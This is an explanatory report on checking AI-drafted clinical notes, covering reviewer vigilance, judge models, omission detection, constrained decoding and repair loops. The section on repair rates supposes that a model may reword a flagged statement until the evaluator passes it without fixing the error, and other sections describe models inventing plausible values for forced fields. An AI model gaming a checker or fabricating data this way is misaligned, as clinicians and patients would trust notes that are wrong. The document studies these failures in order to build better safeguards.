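To know how vigilant reviewers are, a hospital needs to know how many errors were in the drafts and how many remained after signing. Hospitals can easily measure how much clinicians change the drafts, but that measure includes neither number. The review of secure messaging names edit distance as a common measure for AI replies, and in the Davis pilot, the vendor gave Taylor and colleagues a figure for the share of each note that physicians edited.

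Small and colleagues measured editing with the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one text into another. They divided it by the length of the longer text to get a percentage. Suppose the draft in the invented case places the pain in the right hip, but the nurse meant the left. Changing "right" to "left" takes four character changes, or roughly 0.2% of a text as long as the AI summaries at NYU. Shortening "right arm" to "R arm" takes five changes, though the meaning stays the same.

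They also measured how much the edits changed the text's meaning, using a language model that represents each document as a set of numbers. By this measure, editing changed the AI versions by 2.4% and the physician versions by 4.9%. It can easily separate a note about pneumonia from one about a knee replacement, but two notes that differ only in which hip hurts would score as almost identical.

Many edits also don't correct errors. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared drafts with final text in 200 outpatient notes by 73 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine. The changes fell into 713 passages, each of which could involve several kinds of content. Orders for tests and procedures appeared in 40.0% of the passages, symptoms in 30.3%, medicines in 27.3% and diagnoses in 25.9%.

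Only some of these edits fixed clear mistakes, but an edit count weights them all equally. One clinician corrected "Keppra one pump" twice a day to 500 mg twice a day (Keppra is an epilepsy medicine). Another replaced "epilepsy" with the more specific "refractory focal epilepsy", though the draft was not wrong. Others changed "due to" to "likely due to", or added that it had been a pleasure to see the patient.

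The study can't show what the clinicians missed either, because it included only notes with edits and had no recordings to compare them with. Only 4.5% of the edited passages involved abbreviations. That could mean that the scribes rarely got them wrong, or that clinicians rarely noticed the errors.

Self-reports are ambiguous for the same reason. *Ambient AI in primary care* (Blease, Kharko and colleagues, 2026) reports an August 2025 survey of 1,003 British general practitioners, of whom 141 used an AI scribe. Of these users, 41% said they corrected nearly all their generated notes, and 16% said they corrected a tenth or fewer. Those who made few corrections may have had better drafts, simpler patients or less time to read. About two thirds of the users saw 26 or more patients a day.

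The survey is more useful for showing where reviewers should slow down. Users reported the most errors in consultations with several people present (38% of users), with complex histories (35%) and with patients whose first language was not English (31%), and 20% named noisy environments. Hospital wards often combine several of these conditions. But users could report only the errors they noticed, and most had chosen the same product, so the percentages don't establish how often a scribe fails in each setting.

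Editing can also make a draft less complete. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, six emergency physicians in South Korea wrote discharge notes for 50 test cases, with and without AI drafts. JUCM, a journal of urgent care medicine, reports that the edited notes averaged 4.23 out of 5 for completeness, compared with 4.34 for the unedited drafts and 4.03 for the notes physicians wrote by themselves. The loss from editing is small, but any measure of how much the physicians changed would count the edits that caused it as editing effort.

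The NYU residents also cut more than they added when they edited the AI text, removing 396 characters on average and adding 197. This could leave omissions uncorrected, since a reviewer can fix them only by adding text. At Irvine, however, insertions outnumbered deletions by 556 to 393. The Irvine clinicians may have been better placed to notice what was missing because they had seen the patients themselves, while the NYU residents had only read the record.

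### Evidence that few errors cause serious harm

A missed error matters less if it is harmless. In the paediatric trial, 20 of the 44 errors in the two categories remained after review, but the researchers found no seriously consequential discrepancy in any of the 117 final records. Families understood the discharge information about equally well with either kind of document.

That is reassuring for a single department, but only 58 of the records came from AI drafts. Even if 5% of AI-drafted records contained a serious discrepancy, a sample of 58 would contain none about one time in 20. A busy emergency department could discharge 58 patients in a day, so the trial cannot rule out a rate that would matter to a hospital.

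A pilot at Stanford Health Care also found little potential for harm. According to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*, 11 hospital physicians received nightly drafts of hospital course summaries for ten weeks in 2025. The system, which ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, cross-checked each draft against earlier notes and added citations. Physicians used its text for 57% of 384 discharges and gave safety feedback on 100 summaries. They found omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2%.

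Reviewers rated 88 of the 100 unedited summaries as having no potential for harm. They judged one summary likely to cause moderate harm, but two independent investigators examined it and concluded that it posed no risk. Omissions from the summaries mostly concerned plans for stable chronic conditions, doubts about the diagnosis and details that deserved more emphasis. The researchers noted that physicians could identify these omissions during review.

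That last point is partly circular, because the researchers learned of the omissions from the physicians' review. If everyone overlooked an omission, it would not be counted, and the summary might be rated "no harm". The physicians also misjudged how much time the tool saved. Nearly a third thought it saved them more than 15 minutes per summary, but the measured saving averaged 2.9 minutes and was not statistically significant.

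Still, the pilot is good evidence that a well-built system can produce drafts in which experienced physicians rarely see danger. It is weaker evidence for wards where the reviewer is new, tired or unfamiliar with the patient. It also provides little evidence about nursing entries such as blood pressure, where a colleague may act on a wrong value before anyone reads the whole note.

### Nurses as reviewers

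No study seems to have measured how many errors nurses catch when they review AI drafts of their own notes. In the Irvine sample, 6 of the 200 notes came from nurse practitioners, but the results do not report them separately. *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* (2026) simulates nurses' reliance on decision support but does not observe nurses checking documents.

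The closest study comes from Children's Health in Dallas, where surgeons use an AI tool to summarise their notes for the intensive care nurses who receive their patients. *Pediatric nurses put AI-generated surgical handoffs to the test* (Hagland, 2026) reports that nurses evaluated 117 summaries on nine qualities and preferred the AI versions to the surgeons' own on all but two, accuracy and being up to date. The study was a conference presentation about the quality of the summaries, so it does not show whether nurses would have caught a particular error.

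The Dallas nurses faced a difficulty that the physician studies mostly avoid, because they were reviewing text based on a surgeon's words rather than their own. The tool also replaces abbreviations and acronyms with plain English, which is the step where doctors in the paediatric trial missed most of the model's mistakes. Lindsey Patto, one of the presenters, said that some passages made nurses pause and wonder whether the surgeon had meant them. A nurse may suspect an error in such a passage but can't settle it without calling the surgeon.

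Nurses reviewing drafts of their own dictation are better placed to catch errors, because they examined the patient. Flowsheet entries are also short, and checking one number takes less time than reading a paragraph. But a nurse may have hundreds of entries to check in a shift. The nursing simulation paper cites reviews that link overreliance on decision support to task complexity, mental load and the effort of checking. All three could be high on a busy ward, so there is little reason to assume that nurses would miss fewer errors than the physicians did.

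### Which errors most need an automated check

Automated checks are most useful for errors that are dangerous and easy to miss. In the tests by Draper and colleagues, just under a fifth of hallucinations were severe, as were just under a fifth of factual inaccuracies. Suppose a set of drafts contains 100 of each, and reviewers miss hallucinations as often as doctors in the paediatric trial missed additions, and inaccuracies as often as those doctors missed wrong abbreviations. About 18 hallucinations would remain after review, about 3 of them severe, along with about 73 inaccuracies, about 13 of them severe.

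This calculation is rough because it applies the result for abbreviations to every kind of wrong content and assumes that reviewers catch severe errors no more often than minor ones. But it suggests that a product that checks only for hallucinations would target the errors clinicians already catch best. Automated checks should probably cover medicine names, doses, units, left and right, and expanded abbreviations first. A wrong value in any of these can read as naturally as the correct one, and software can compare many of them with the transcript or the record.

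Omissions should come next, because they made up most of the severe errors in the same tests. No study here reports how often clinicians catch omissions in clinical notes. In the patient-message simulation, most physicians sent replies that lacked an urgent warning, which suggests that clinicians may often miss omissions in notes too. Software can check whether a required allergy field is empty, but it would need much more clinical knowledge to detect that a reply about vomiting should have mentioned diabetes.

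In the invented case, the nurse knows that nobody inspected the wound, so "clean and dry" would probably stand out. A made-up pulse of 78 might not, because the nurse did read out a pulse and 78 is an ordinary number. Pain in the right hip might not either, because any reader would expect it after an operation on that side. If the draft leaves out the penicillin rash, the nurse has nothing on the page to notice. An automated check would therefore add most for the pulse, the side of the pain and the allergy. The wound description needs a check too, because doctors in the paediatric trial let 4 of 22 additions through, and a nurse who signs at the end of a shift may not remember which patients' wounds they inspected.

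## Building the checks a draft must pass

Software can compare a pulse with a range in milliseconds for almost nothing, while the most thorough completeness check described below costs about 45 cents a note. Running the cheap checks first makes sense because they can reject a draft that is cut off mid-sentence before it reaches an expensive review.

The time a check takes also matters. The slower checks use a judge model, a second language model that reads the source and the draft and reports errors. *Artificial Authority*, a review of such judges in health care, describes a study in which the judge took 22 seconds to rate a summary, while physicians needed about ten minutes. A nurse at the bedside would still notice a 22-second wait. Discharge summaries leave more time. The Stanford pilot's tool checked its drafts for hallucinations before emailing them overnight, according to epocrates.

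### Structure and required fields

The check that needs the fewest resources tests whether the draft fits the form. Every required field must have an entry, each entry must be of a type the field accepts, and the text must not be cut off.

Software can also restrict the model while it writes by ruling out any next word that would break the schema. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) used this method in a system that checks text against a patient's record, but the model occasionally repeated a meaningless pattern until it reached its length limit, and the software could not read the result. The finished output therefore still needs a structural check.

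The restriction can also cause errors. If the pulse field accepts only a number, a draft that leaves it blank fails the check. The model then has to supply a number even when an alarm drowned out the nurse's voice, and the invented pulse passes. Every field that a nurse might be unable to fill needs an explicit option such as "not obtained".

Judge models need the same structural check, because their answers can be unreadable too. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested 18 judge setups in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, and one setup gave 14 unreadable answers out of 1,214. They counted an unreadable answer as "no error found", which is reasonable for scoring an experiment, but a hospital system that did the same would fail open, passing drafts without a readable verdict.

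In the invented case, a structural check stops "98/54" from entering a field for a single number. It also catches an empty pulse field, and an empty wound field if the form requires an entry there. But it passes a pulse of 78 and a wound description of "clean and dry", because both entries fit the form.

### Units, ranges and drug names

Simple rules can catch values that are impossible or make no sense. A range check rejects the temperature of 13.7°C that one scribe recorded, and a unit check rejects "Keppra one pump". Checking names against a list of licensed medicines catches misspellings, like the one most physicians missed in the patient-message simulation.

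These rules can show that a value is wrong, but not that it is right. The nifedipine and the halved paracetamol dose from the census would both pass, because the medicine is real and the dose is plausible.

Range checks need two sets of limits, one for impossible values and one for dangerous values. A systolic blood pressure of 980 is a mistake, and the system should hold it back. A reading of 98/54 is possible and worrying, so the system should deliver it quickly and draw attention to it. With only one set of limits, the software might hold back a reading that a colleague needs to see.

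### Support in the transcript

The simplest way to check a draft against the conversation is to search the transcript for every number and medicine name in the draft. This would catch a draft that lists nifedipine when the transcript mentions only ibuprofen, or a pulse of 78 when nobody said "78". The software has to recognise that "ninety-eight over fifty-four" and "98/54" are the same reading.

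Coincidences can defeat this search. The patient in the hypothetical case is 72, so if the nurse mentions the age, a made-up pulse of 72 will match it. Source links, which connect each statement in the draft to the words or chart entry it came from, make this less likely. Software can require the link for a pulse to lead to words about the pulse.

A nurse might express a statement such as "wound healing well" in many ways, so matching words is not enough to check it. A judge model can compare meanings instead. To measure how well judges do this, Fox, Markham and colleagues built a benchmark of 500 pairs of notes, released in August 2026. Each pair has a clean note and a copy with one planted error, which is an added or altered fact in 202 pairs and a removed fact in 298.

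The notes come from 117 simulated consultations. Two public collections of consultations include reference notes by clinicians, but these were too unreliable to use as an answer key. All 98 notes that the researchers audited had material discrepancies with their transcripts, averaging about seven per note in one collection and eleven in the other. The researchers therefore had models list the facts in each transcript and other models audit the lists, then used the lists to repair the reference notes.

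They then compared eight judge designs. The designs differed in whether the judge looked only for unsupported content or also for missing content, whether it gave a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10, and whether it answered once or eight times. The main measure was how often a judge rated the flawed note below its clean copy, with a tie counting as half. A judge that guessed would score 0.5. The eight designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 for added or altered content.

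A ward has no clean copy to compare a draft with, so detection and false-alarm rates are more useful there. In the simplest design, a judge model answered one yes-or-no question about unsupported content. It flagged 84.0% of the notes with added or altered content and 8.9% of the clean ones. With a judge from a different developer, the figures were 92.6% and 2.7%. A single judge call cost roughly half a cent, so this is probably the best value of the model-based checks.

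Natural errors may be harder to catch than planted ones. Fox and colleagues also ran their best design on 300 clinical texts, about half of which contained an error that physicians had labelled. The design caught 51.3% of the flawed texts and raised false alarms on 10% of the others. The task was also harder because the judge had no transcript for these texts.

A transcript check can prove only that the draft matches the transcript. If the speech recogniser turned "right" into "left", a draft that puts the pain on the left will pass. In the invented case, the check should catch the made-up pulse and the description of the wound. It should also catch a draft that moves the pain to the right hip.

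### Agreement with the record

Software can use a database query to check a draft against the structured parts of the record, such as the allergy list and the table of medicines. In *DOSSIER*, Zhang, Nagesh and colleagues (2024) had a language model write the query. Their system first maps the medical terms in a statement to a standard vocabulary, so a statement that the patient received a vasodilator (a drug that widens blood vessels) matches an entry for nitroprusside, a drug of that type. The same step could connect a penicillin allergy to an order for amoxicillin.

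Earlier notes are mostly free text, which is harder to search. The VeriFact system splits a draft into short statements and splits the patient's earlier notes into facts. For each statement, it retrieves up to 50 of the most relevant facts. A judge model then labels the statement as supported, not supported or not addressed by the record. In one example, a draft summary gave worsening septic shock as the reason for a patient's intubation. According to the nursing notes, the patient was intubated for a procedure, so the judge model labelled the statement as not supported.

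The version of VeriFact published in *NEJM AI* in December 2025 agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of statements, according to HLTH's *Stanford’s VeriFact Uses AI To Verify LLM-Generated Clinical Records* (2026). The clinicians agreed with one another on at most 88.5%. The test covered 100 patients at one Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026) explain in *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* that the patients' records were mainly intensive care notes, radiology reports and cardiology reports.

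The comparison is not quite fair to the clinicians. The 88.5% measures how often clinicians agreed with each other, but the system was compared with a majority vote of three clinicians, which is more consistent than any one clinician's opinion. The two figures may also refer to different kinds of statement. In the 2025 version of the paper, the system did best on whole sentences, with 92.7% agreement. On the short statements for which clinicians reached 88.5%, it reached 88.8%. It is probably safer to conclude that the system does about as well as one clinician.

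High overall agreement with clinicians is also weak evidence that a checker's flags are correct. The record supported most statements in the model-written summaries. If 90% of the statements in a summary are supported, a checker that approves everything will agree with the clinicians 90% of the time. When at least one clinician thought the record did not support a statement, the clinicians agreed with each other only about a third of the time, so a hospital should expect disagreement over many of the flags.

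The system agreed with clinicians more often when it searched more widely. When it retrieved five facts for each short statement, it matched their judgment of whether the record supported the statement 72.1% of the time. With 50 facts, agreement rose to 89.3%. It fell to 84.1% when the search covered only the current admission. Such a limited search could miss allergies, which may appear only in notes from years ago.

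A more basic problem with ambient notes is that much of what a nurse dictates is new. The blood pressure of 98/54 is not in the record yet, so the system would label it "not addressed", the same label it would give an invented pulse. Clinicians' summaries of the same patients also contained information from outside the available notes, and the system's best agreement on those summaries was 79.2%, compared with 89.3%. Record checks should therefore concentrate on background facts such as allergies, regular medicines, past diagnoses and the side of an operation.

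VeriFact also treats the record as true, so in the invented case it would report the penicillin rash as unsupported. The check can show that the rash and the allergy field conflict, but a person has to find out which is correct.

### Comparison with past replies

Another kind of checker compares a draft with what clinicians wrote in similar situations. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) describes one built for replies to patients at Stanford. The checker searches past messages to the same physician and department, and gives a judge model up to five similar ones with the clinicians' replies. The judge model then looks for errors in the draft and sorts them into 59 types.

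A physician reviewed 100 of the drafts to test the judge. When the judge was given the past replies, its error labels matched the physician's exactly on 50 drafts, including those where neither found an error. Without the past replies, the labels matched on 33. The past replies clearly helped, but the judge still missed 43 of the 102 errors that the physician labelled, and 75 of its own 134 labels were wrong. It would be more useful for deciding which drafts to review first than for blocking them.

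Past replies also show only what is usual, so a checker built from them can't verify that a draft is true. Suppose a hospital built a similar checker from nursing assessments written on the second day after a hip replacement. Most of these would describe the wound, so the checker could flag a draft that doesn't. But it would not flag an invented "clean and dry", because that is a normal description at that stage.

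### Completeness

The judges that did well on added and altered content mostly failed on omissions. In the benchmark, the same eight designs scored 0.50 to 0.63 when a fact was missing, and guessing would score 0.5. None was accurate enough to use on single notes. The best-scoring design caught 8.3% of notes with an omission and flagged 6.5% of clean notes, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Two yes-or-no designs caught just over 40% of notes with an omission, but they also flagged about 32% of clean notes.

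Fox and colleagues attribute the judge's difficulty catching omissions to the lack of any text to look up in the transcript. Changing the instructions, asking the judge eight times and using software to improve the prompt all failed to solve the problem.

It helped to list the facts in the transcript first and then check the note for each one. The judge then answers specific questions, such as whether the note records the penicillin rash, rather than a general one about whether anything is missing. Fox and colleagues tested two versions of this method.

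In the pipeline version, one model lists the facts in the transcript without access to the note, about 39 per consultation. Another removes weak or duplicate facts and grades the rest by importance. A judge then checks whether each fact is in the note, and the system flags the note if any critical fact is missing. The pipeline caught 24.6% of the notes with an omission, wrongly flagged 2.7% of clean notes, and cost about 45 cents a note.

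The single-prompt version has a model list the facts, check them and score the note out of ten in one call. Any score below ten flags the note. A majority vote over three runs caught 36.9% of the notes with an omission, with false alarms on 6.2% of clean notes. Fox and colleagues put the cost at 4.6 cents a note. The method worked only when the model was allowed to reason before answering. Without that reasoning, it caught 10.3% of omissions in a smaller set of notes, barely more than its false-alarm rate of 9.6%.

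The cheaper version finds more problems, but its flags are less helpful. It gives the nurse a score of nine and no explanation, so the nurse has to compare the whole note with the conversation. The pipeline names the missing fact and quotes the transcript, so the nurse can check the flag much faster.

Two further experiments show that the pipeline should judge each fact separately and act on each verdict individually. When the researchers gave an ordinary judge the list of facts but still asked for one overall score, its result rose only from 0.57 to 0.63. With a separate verdict on each fact, the result was 0.79. Averaging those verdicts makes omissions hard to detect, because clean notes contained an average of 95.3% of the listed facts and notes with an omission still contained 92.9%. At the same false-alarm rate, a threshold on the average caught 7.6% of omissions, while flagging any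 missing critical fact caught 20.6%.

Drafts that go through the pipeline still need the check for unsupported content. An invented fact doesn't make a note less complete, and the pipeline's completeness score did poorly on added and altered content (0.66).

The pipeline and the single prompt both miss nearly all omissions when the missing fact still appears somewhere else in the note. Of the 57 such omissions in the benchmark, the pipeline caught none and the single prompt caught four. These omissions matter because in 55 of 61 cases across the full set, the remaining mention was under a different heading from the one removed, where a colleague may not look for it. Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section separately, but they have not tested this.

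Their notes had no structured fields, so the results may not apply to flowsheets. One advantage of flowsheets is that the hospital has already decided what each assessment should contain. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025) shows how well checking for required content can work. Clinicians named the key facts for each discharge summary, and several models voted on whether the summary included them. The vote's agreement with a panel of seven physicians was 0.81, where 1 is perfect.

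A ward could list the key facts once for each type of assessment, so that a missing pulse, wound description or allergy would always trigger a flag. A fixed list would not include unexpected findings, such as new pain in the other leg, so the system still needs a list drawn from the conversation.

### How many flags to expect

Suppose a hospital runs these checks on 1,000 notes, and 154 of them contain an omission, the same 15.4% rate as in the census by Fox and colleagues. At the benchmark rates, the pipeline would flag about 61 notes, of which 38 would have an omission, and it would miss 116. The single prompt would flag about 109, of which 57 would have an omission, and it would miss 97. Someone would have to review every flag, and either method would still miss most of the omissions.

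These rates did not hold for notes from commercial products. Fox and colleagues ran both versions on 261 notes from the census, of which 87 had a confirmed omission and 174 had no confirmed error. The pipeline flagged 51.7% of the notes with an omission and 22.4% of the others. The single prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%, respectively. The table applies each set of rates to the same 1,000 notes.

| Version and source of the rates | Notes flagged | With an omission | False alarms | Omission notes missed |
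|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline, benchmark | 61 | 38 | 23 | 116 |
| Single prompt, benchmark | 109 | 57 | 52 | 97 |
| Pipeline, commercial scribes | 270 | 80 | 190 | 74 |
| Single prompt, commercial scribes | 505 | 131 | 374 | 23 |
| Single prompt, commercial scribes, new threshold | 94 | 50 | 44 | 104 |

The change occurs mainly because a benchmark note lacks one fact, while a commercial scribe's note may lack several. Some of the false alarms are probably real omissions that the census's strict reviewers did not confirm, so the true number of false alarms may be lower. Still, a hospital that planned for 61 flags and got 270 would struggle to review them.

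In the last row, the single prompt flags only scores below eight. This makes the workload manageable again, but the researchers chose the new threshold using the same notes they tested it on, so it may do worse on other notes. At the original threshold, the false-alarm rate also ranged from 30% to 71% across the three products. A hospital should therefore set the threshold on its own notes, separately for each product. Nobody has yet done this for the pipeline, but its flags were informative. In about three quarters of the omission notes it flagged, it named the missing fact that the census had confirmed.

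People also miss many omissions. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians found only 50.4% of them, even with the source document beside them. That is better than either version did on the benchmark, but few nurses have time to read a transcript alongside every note.

### When the judge repeats the writer's mistakes

A judge is less useful if it makes the same mistakes as the model that wrote the draft. If a model wrongly takes "PT" to mean physiotherapy when it writes a note, it may repeat the mistake when it checks the note. The risk seems highest when the writer and judge are the same model or come from one family, meaning that one developer built them in similar ways from similar data. In their 2025 paper, Chung and colleagues used one Llama model to write the summaries, split them into statements and judge the statements. They did not measure how many errors the model approved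 as a result. Their 2026 dataset also includes verdicts from Gemma and Qwen models, so other researchers could now investigate this.

Using a judge from a different developer is a sensible precaution, but the evidence for it is indirect. In the census, a model from another developer found errors in almost twice as many notes under the same instructions, but it may have caught different errors or just been stricter. Two successive models from the same family also differed when they graded how serious various details were, with agreement of 0.18, barely above chance. Two models from different families reached 0.66 after the researchers gave them written grading rules. Clear rules may matter as much as who built the judge.

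Models from different developers make some of the same mistakes. A Gemini judge had the same weakness as the GPT judge in the main benchmark, scoring 0.95 to 0.96 on added or altered content and 0.55 to 0.68 on omissions. The judges also all read the same transcript, so one misheard word can cause errors in all of them. Evidence from a different source is more useful than another model judge. In the invented case, the best check on the pulse would be a reading from a bedside monitor.

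### Vendors' claims about their own checks

The automatic checking a vendor advertises may not cover the errors a buyer cares about. Fox and colleagues published the instructions for a judge that their company, Composo, uses commercially, and they include the line "Omissions are NOT errors". The judge flagged 16.4% of the notes with an omission and 12.1% of the clean ones. Few vendors publish this much detail, and a buyer who hadn't seen the instructions could easily assume that the judge checked for omissions.

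Composo also designed the pipeline, so these results need the same caution. The pipeline works much like the process that produced the benchmark, which could give it an unfair advantage. The researchers' best evidence against this is that a simpler method, with its own prompts and lists of facts, was about as good at telling flawed notes from clean ones. They also had a physician review ten notes on which the pipeline and an ordinary judge disagreed, without knowing which had given which verdict. The physician agreed with the pipeline every time, but was one of the authors. As with the census, the data and prompts are public.

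Buyers should ask vendors which kinds of error a check looks for, what it compares the draft with, whose notes they tested it on and how often it flags notes without errors. The last question matters because one method in the benchmark caught 99.0% of the notes with an omission but also flagged 98.7% of the clean ones.

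## When output is missing or malformed

The checks described so far need a draft to examine, and sometimes the model doesn't produce one. It may return nothing, stop halfway or decline the request, or its reply may not fit the form. Software can detect most of these failures more easily than an invented pulse reading. Deciding what to do next is harder, because retrying can recover from a dropped connection but can also let a bad draft through the checks.

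### Telling the failures apart

Aalto University's *Validation, Errors, and Fallbacks*, part of a programming course, distinguishes between requests that fail, replies that arrive in an unexpected form and content that the application can't use. It advises developers to choose a response to each in advance, because a program that improvises tends to behave inconsistently. For a documentation system, the choices might look like this:

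| Failure | What the software receives | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid structure | A complete reply that does not fit the form | Ask for one repair, naming the faulty field |
| Truncation | A reply that stops early | Discard the unfinished text and process the dictation in shorter pieces |
| Timeout | Nothing within the time allowed | Retry briefly, then tell the nurse to chart by hand |
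| Refusal | A notice that the provider declined the request | Send the request to a second model that the hospital has tested |
| Empty reply | A normal reply with no content | Retry once, then report the dictation as failed |
| Checker down | A draft with no verdict | Hold back whatever that checker should have covered |

Refusals and empty replies can look like successes. When one of Anthropic's Claude models refuses a request, the software receives the same status code as for a normal answer, according to the company's *Refusals and fallback*. A monitor that counts only error codes will miss the refusal.

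An empty reply can also look like a careful decision not to answer. In one test in *PhantomFill* (2026), a study of how models fill in forms, a software incompatibility caused a model to return nothing in 35 of 40 trials where the question had no answer. The model also returned nothing when the answer was available. On a ward, the system should never turn an empty reply into a row of blank cells, because the nurse could not tell that the dictation had failed.

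When a checker is down, the draft still looks ready to file. The system can withhold just the parts that need that checker. In the invented case, the software can check the blood pressure of 98/54 against a range and the transcript without a judge model, so the nurse can confirm it at once. The wound description needs the judge model, so it stays out of the note until the model is running again or the nurse writes the entry.

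### Constrained decoding and the missing "unknown"

Designers can prevent most structural errors with constrained decoding, the method VeriFact used. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible token (a word or part of a word), and the software blocks the tokens that would break the schema.

*ExtractBench* (2026), a test of data extraction from long documents, found that constrained decoding works best for short, simple forms. Providers support only some schema features and reject forms that use others. Even with constrained decoding, no model in the test produced valid output for a 369-field form about company filings. Newer models may do better, but a hospital flowsheet can be much longer. Searching for the relevant rows first, as Corbeil and colleagues do, would keep the form small.

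Output in a valid format is no more likely to be correct. *Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition* (2026) tested models that label medical terms in Japanese clinical text. In seven of them, constrained decoding, which restricts output to a required format, changed the F1 score by between −0.014 and +0.008. Another model, which normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, found no correct terms when the constraint also covered its reasoning. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) gives a likely explanation, which is that a small model may need room for intermediate steps that a rigid format doesn't allow. The study calls the worrying result "wrong answer, valid schema". Designers can avoid part of this problem by letting the model reason freely and restricting only its final answer.

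A required field with no "unknown" option can lead a model to invent a pulse. Suppose the model assigns a 90% probability to "unclear" and spreads the other 10% over various numbers, including 2% for 78. The field accepts only numbers, so the software removes "unclear" and rescales the remaining probabilities. The probability of 78 rises from 2% to 20%, which may make it the most likely entry. The finished note contains an ordinary pulse and no sign that "unclear" was originally the most likely entry.

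Some instructions make this worse by telling the model what to invent. *SO-Bench* (2025), which tests extraction from images, instructed models to fill a missing required field with the form's default or, if there was no default, with the first value on the field's picklist. This keeps the output valid in a benchmark, but the same rule would record an inaudible pain score as "no pain" if the picklist started at zero.

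Adding an "unknown" option helps only if the model uses it. In PhantomFill, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus nearly always chose it when they had no evidence, but small models were less reliable. With the format enforced, some small models used the option only in a field where it made no difference and invented the rest of the answer in every trial. A hospital that runs a small model on its own computers to protect privacy should therefore first test whether the model uses the option in the fields that matter.

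One "unknown" option may not be enough for nursing. If the system misses a pulse reading, it can ask the nurse to repeat the number, but if nobody inspected the wound, the nurse has to go back to the patient. Separate options for "not heard" and "not assessed" would distinguish these cases.

### Accept, repair or abstain

Some drafts will still fail a check, and the system then needs a rule for when to try again and when to give up. Dehkalani, Shankaran and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Structured Clinical Data Analysis*, provide one of the most complete procedures. Their system, CLEAR-Med, answers researchers' questions about a database of 532 newborns whose brains were short of oxygen around birth. It does not write notes, but a documentation system could use the same loop:

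1. A model turns the question into a database query, runs the query and drafts an answer from the result.
2. Conventional software checks the query, the result and the draft. It tests, for example, whether the query selected the right patients and whether the arithmetic, units and ranges are correct.
3. If the draft passes, a model from another provider reviews all the evidence and chooses to accept, repair or abstain.
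4. If the reviewer accepts the draft, the system delivers it together with the query behind it.
5. If a software check fails or the reviewer asks for a repair, the first model receives an instruction that identifies the problem. It writes a new query and a new draft, and every check runs again.
6. If the second attempt fails, the system gives no answer and lists the reasons. It also abstains whenever the reviewing model is unavailable or its reply is malformed.

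The reviewer can't correct a number itself. If it could, the new number would reach the user without going through the checks.

In the invented case, "98/54" would fail the software check because the field takes a single number. The repair instruction would name the field, and the model could split the reading into systolic and diastolic values. A pulse of 78 would fail because nobody said it in the recording. The model should replace it with "not heard". If it returns 80 instead, the system should leave the field blank and ask the nurse.

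Dehkalani and colleagues prove that every answer the system delivers from this loop has all the properties the software checks test for, provided that the database runs queries faithfully and each check passes only drafts that really have the property it tests. The proof is short because the system delivers a draft only if it passes every check, and otherwise abstains.

The guarantee covers only properties that someone has written a reliable check for. A rule that the pulse must be between 20 and 250 would reject values outside that range, but an invented pulse of 78 would pass. The guarantee doesn't cover clinical judgments or the verdicts of judge models, which miss some errors.

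Nobody has yet tested the whole loop. Dehkalani and colleagues measured only the first model. They asked it 25 questions five times each, and 83 of its 125 answers were correct (66.4%). It was right every time on counting questions but only 30% of the time on comparisons between groups. We don't know how many of the 42 wrong answers the later checks would stop, or how many correct ones they would block. The first model also took almost three minutes in one timing test, which is fine for a researcher but probably too long for a nurse at the bedside.

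### How often repair succeeds

*A Multi-Agent Pipeline for Source-Grounded Synthetic Note Generation from Longitudinal Structured EHR* (Fatehi, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes MedNotes, a system that turns coded records of diagnoses, medicines and test results into artificial notes for training other models. GPT-4.1 writes each note, and other models score its accuracy, completeness and structure. The system accepts a note only if it meets all the thresholds and has no critical hallucination. Otherwise it sends the note back with a list of errors and a list of passages to keep, so that the repair does not damage the correct parts, and it stops after three rounds.

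Of 1,485 notes, 1,031 passed in the first round. In the second round, 266 of the remaining 454 passed (59%), and in the third, 60 of the remaining 188 passed (32%). The system discarded the last 128.

How often notes eventually passed depended on the kind of failure. Of the 39 notes whose only problem was a critical hallucination, 34 passed. Notes with factual errors passed almost as often (124 of 158), followed by those with structural problems (71 of 116). Only 8 of the 16 incomplete notes passed, although with so few notes the true rate could be anywhere from 25% to 75%. Omissions are probably harder to fix because the model has to find the missing fact and add it correctly, whereas it can fix a hallucination by deleting a sentence.

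These figures probably overstate how many notes became correct. A note counted as rescued if it passed MedNotes' own evaluators, and nobody independently counted the errors that remained. A model that receives the evaluator's exact objection may reword the statement until it passes without correcting the error. One physician informally reviewed a small number of notes and found them readable and faithful to the records.

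MedNotes also had an easier task than a scribe, because the coded record contained everything the note needed, whereas a recording may not include the patient's pulse.

### Salvaging unfinished text

A truncated draft often contains useful material, so a designer may want to keep it and ask the model to finish. Adewuyi, Moyondafoluwa and colleagues (2026) studied this in *MamaReason*. They gave a model 434 descriptions of maternal and child health cases and allowed it 3,000 tokens to reason and give a diagnosis. In 94 cases it returned no usable answer, almost always because it reached the limit while still reasoning.

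A higher limit might not have helped much. Of the 102 cases without an answer at 2,000 tokens, only eight had one by 3,000. In many of the unfinished texts, the model kept returning to a diagnosis it had already chosen.

The researchers then had the model continue each unfinished text and give its answer in the required format. All 94 resulting answers were valid and would pass a structural check, but the researchers' counts imply that only 54 (57%) were correct, compared with 285 of the 340 answers (84%) that the model had finished without help. Accuracy may have been lower because the unfinished cases were harder.

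Continuing an unfinished output can also change its content. In 75 of the unfinished texts, the model had already reached a diagnosis, and the continuation matched it in 67. One continuation shortened "postpartum hemorrhage due to coagulopathy" (heavy bleeding after birth caused by a clotting problem) to "postpartum hemorrhage", so a reader would not have known to treat the clotting problem. Another replaced juvenile arthritis with bone cancer, which was the correct diagnosis.

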